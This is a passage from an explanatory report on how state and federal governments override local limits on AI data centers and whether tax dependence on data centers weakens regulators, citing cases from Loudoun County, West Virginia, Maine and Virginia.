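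The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, also wants Congress to bar presidents from using emergency powers to override local zoning (AI Now Institute, *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*). A bill the House passed in September would require state regulators to consider charging data centers for the cost of their power, according to News From The States (2026), but regulators could reject the idea.

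States override counties as well. West Virginia's 2025 law stops counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The law also leaves the host county only about 30 percent of the property tax from these projects. In Hood County, Texas, officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene, Resilience reports. New Hampshire lawmakers defeated a bill similar to West Virginia's in May 2026.

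### Whether dependence weakens regulators

A government that relies on data centers for revenue may be reluctant to regulate the companies that own them. Loudoun County, which expects about 40 percent of its general fund to come from data centers, would lose most of its revenue from taxing servers within five years if companies stopped replacing them. The companies can therefore put pressure on the county without closing any data centers.

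Some evidence suggests that this kind of dependence matters. The Rockefeller Institute reports that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April 2026 because it didn't exempt a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. Mills said she would have signed it with the exemption. She blocked the moratorium because of hopes for a project that had not yet paid much tax.

Loudoun County is evidence that a government can depend on data centers and still restrict them. Its board ended their automatic approval in 2025, even though the county relies on them more than almost any other. Prince William County's higher tax on computer equipment is weaker evidence, because a government that depends on an industry also has reason to want more money from it.

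All of these decisions concern buildings and taxes rather than AI rules. Glenn Youngkin, then Virginia's governor, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, arguing that it would discourage investment and jobs. New York, which has far fewer data centers, passed the RAISE Act. This contrast fits the theory, but Youngkin is a Republican and might have vetoed the bill anyway. California also passed a law on advanced AI in 2025, even though it depends heavily on income tax from technology workers.

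A better test would compare counties with similar numbers of data centers but different tax rules. Some states exempt servers from local property tax, so their counties get the noise and traffic but much less tax revenue. If dependence on that revenue weakens regulators, those counties should have adopted more of the 603 restrictions than counties that can tax the servers.
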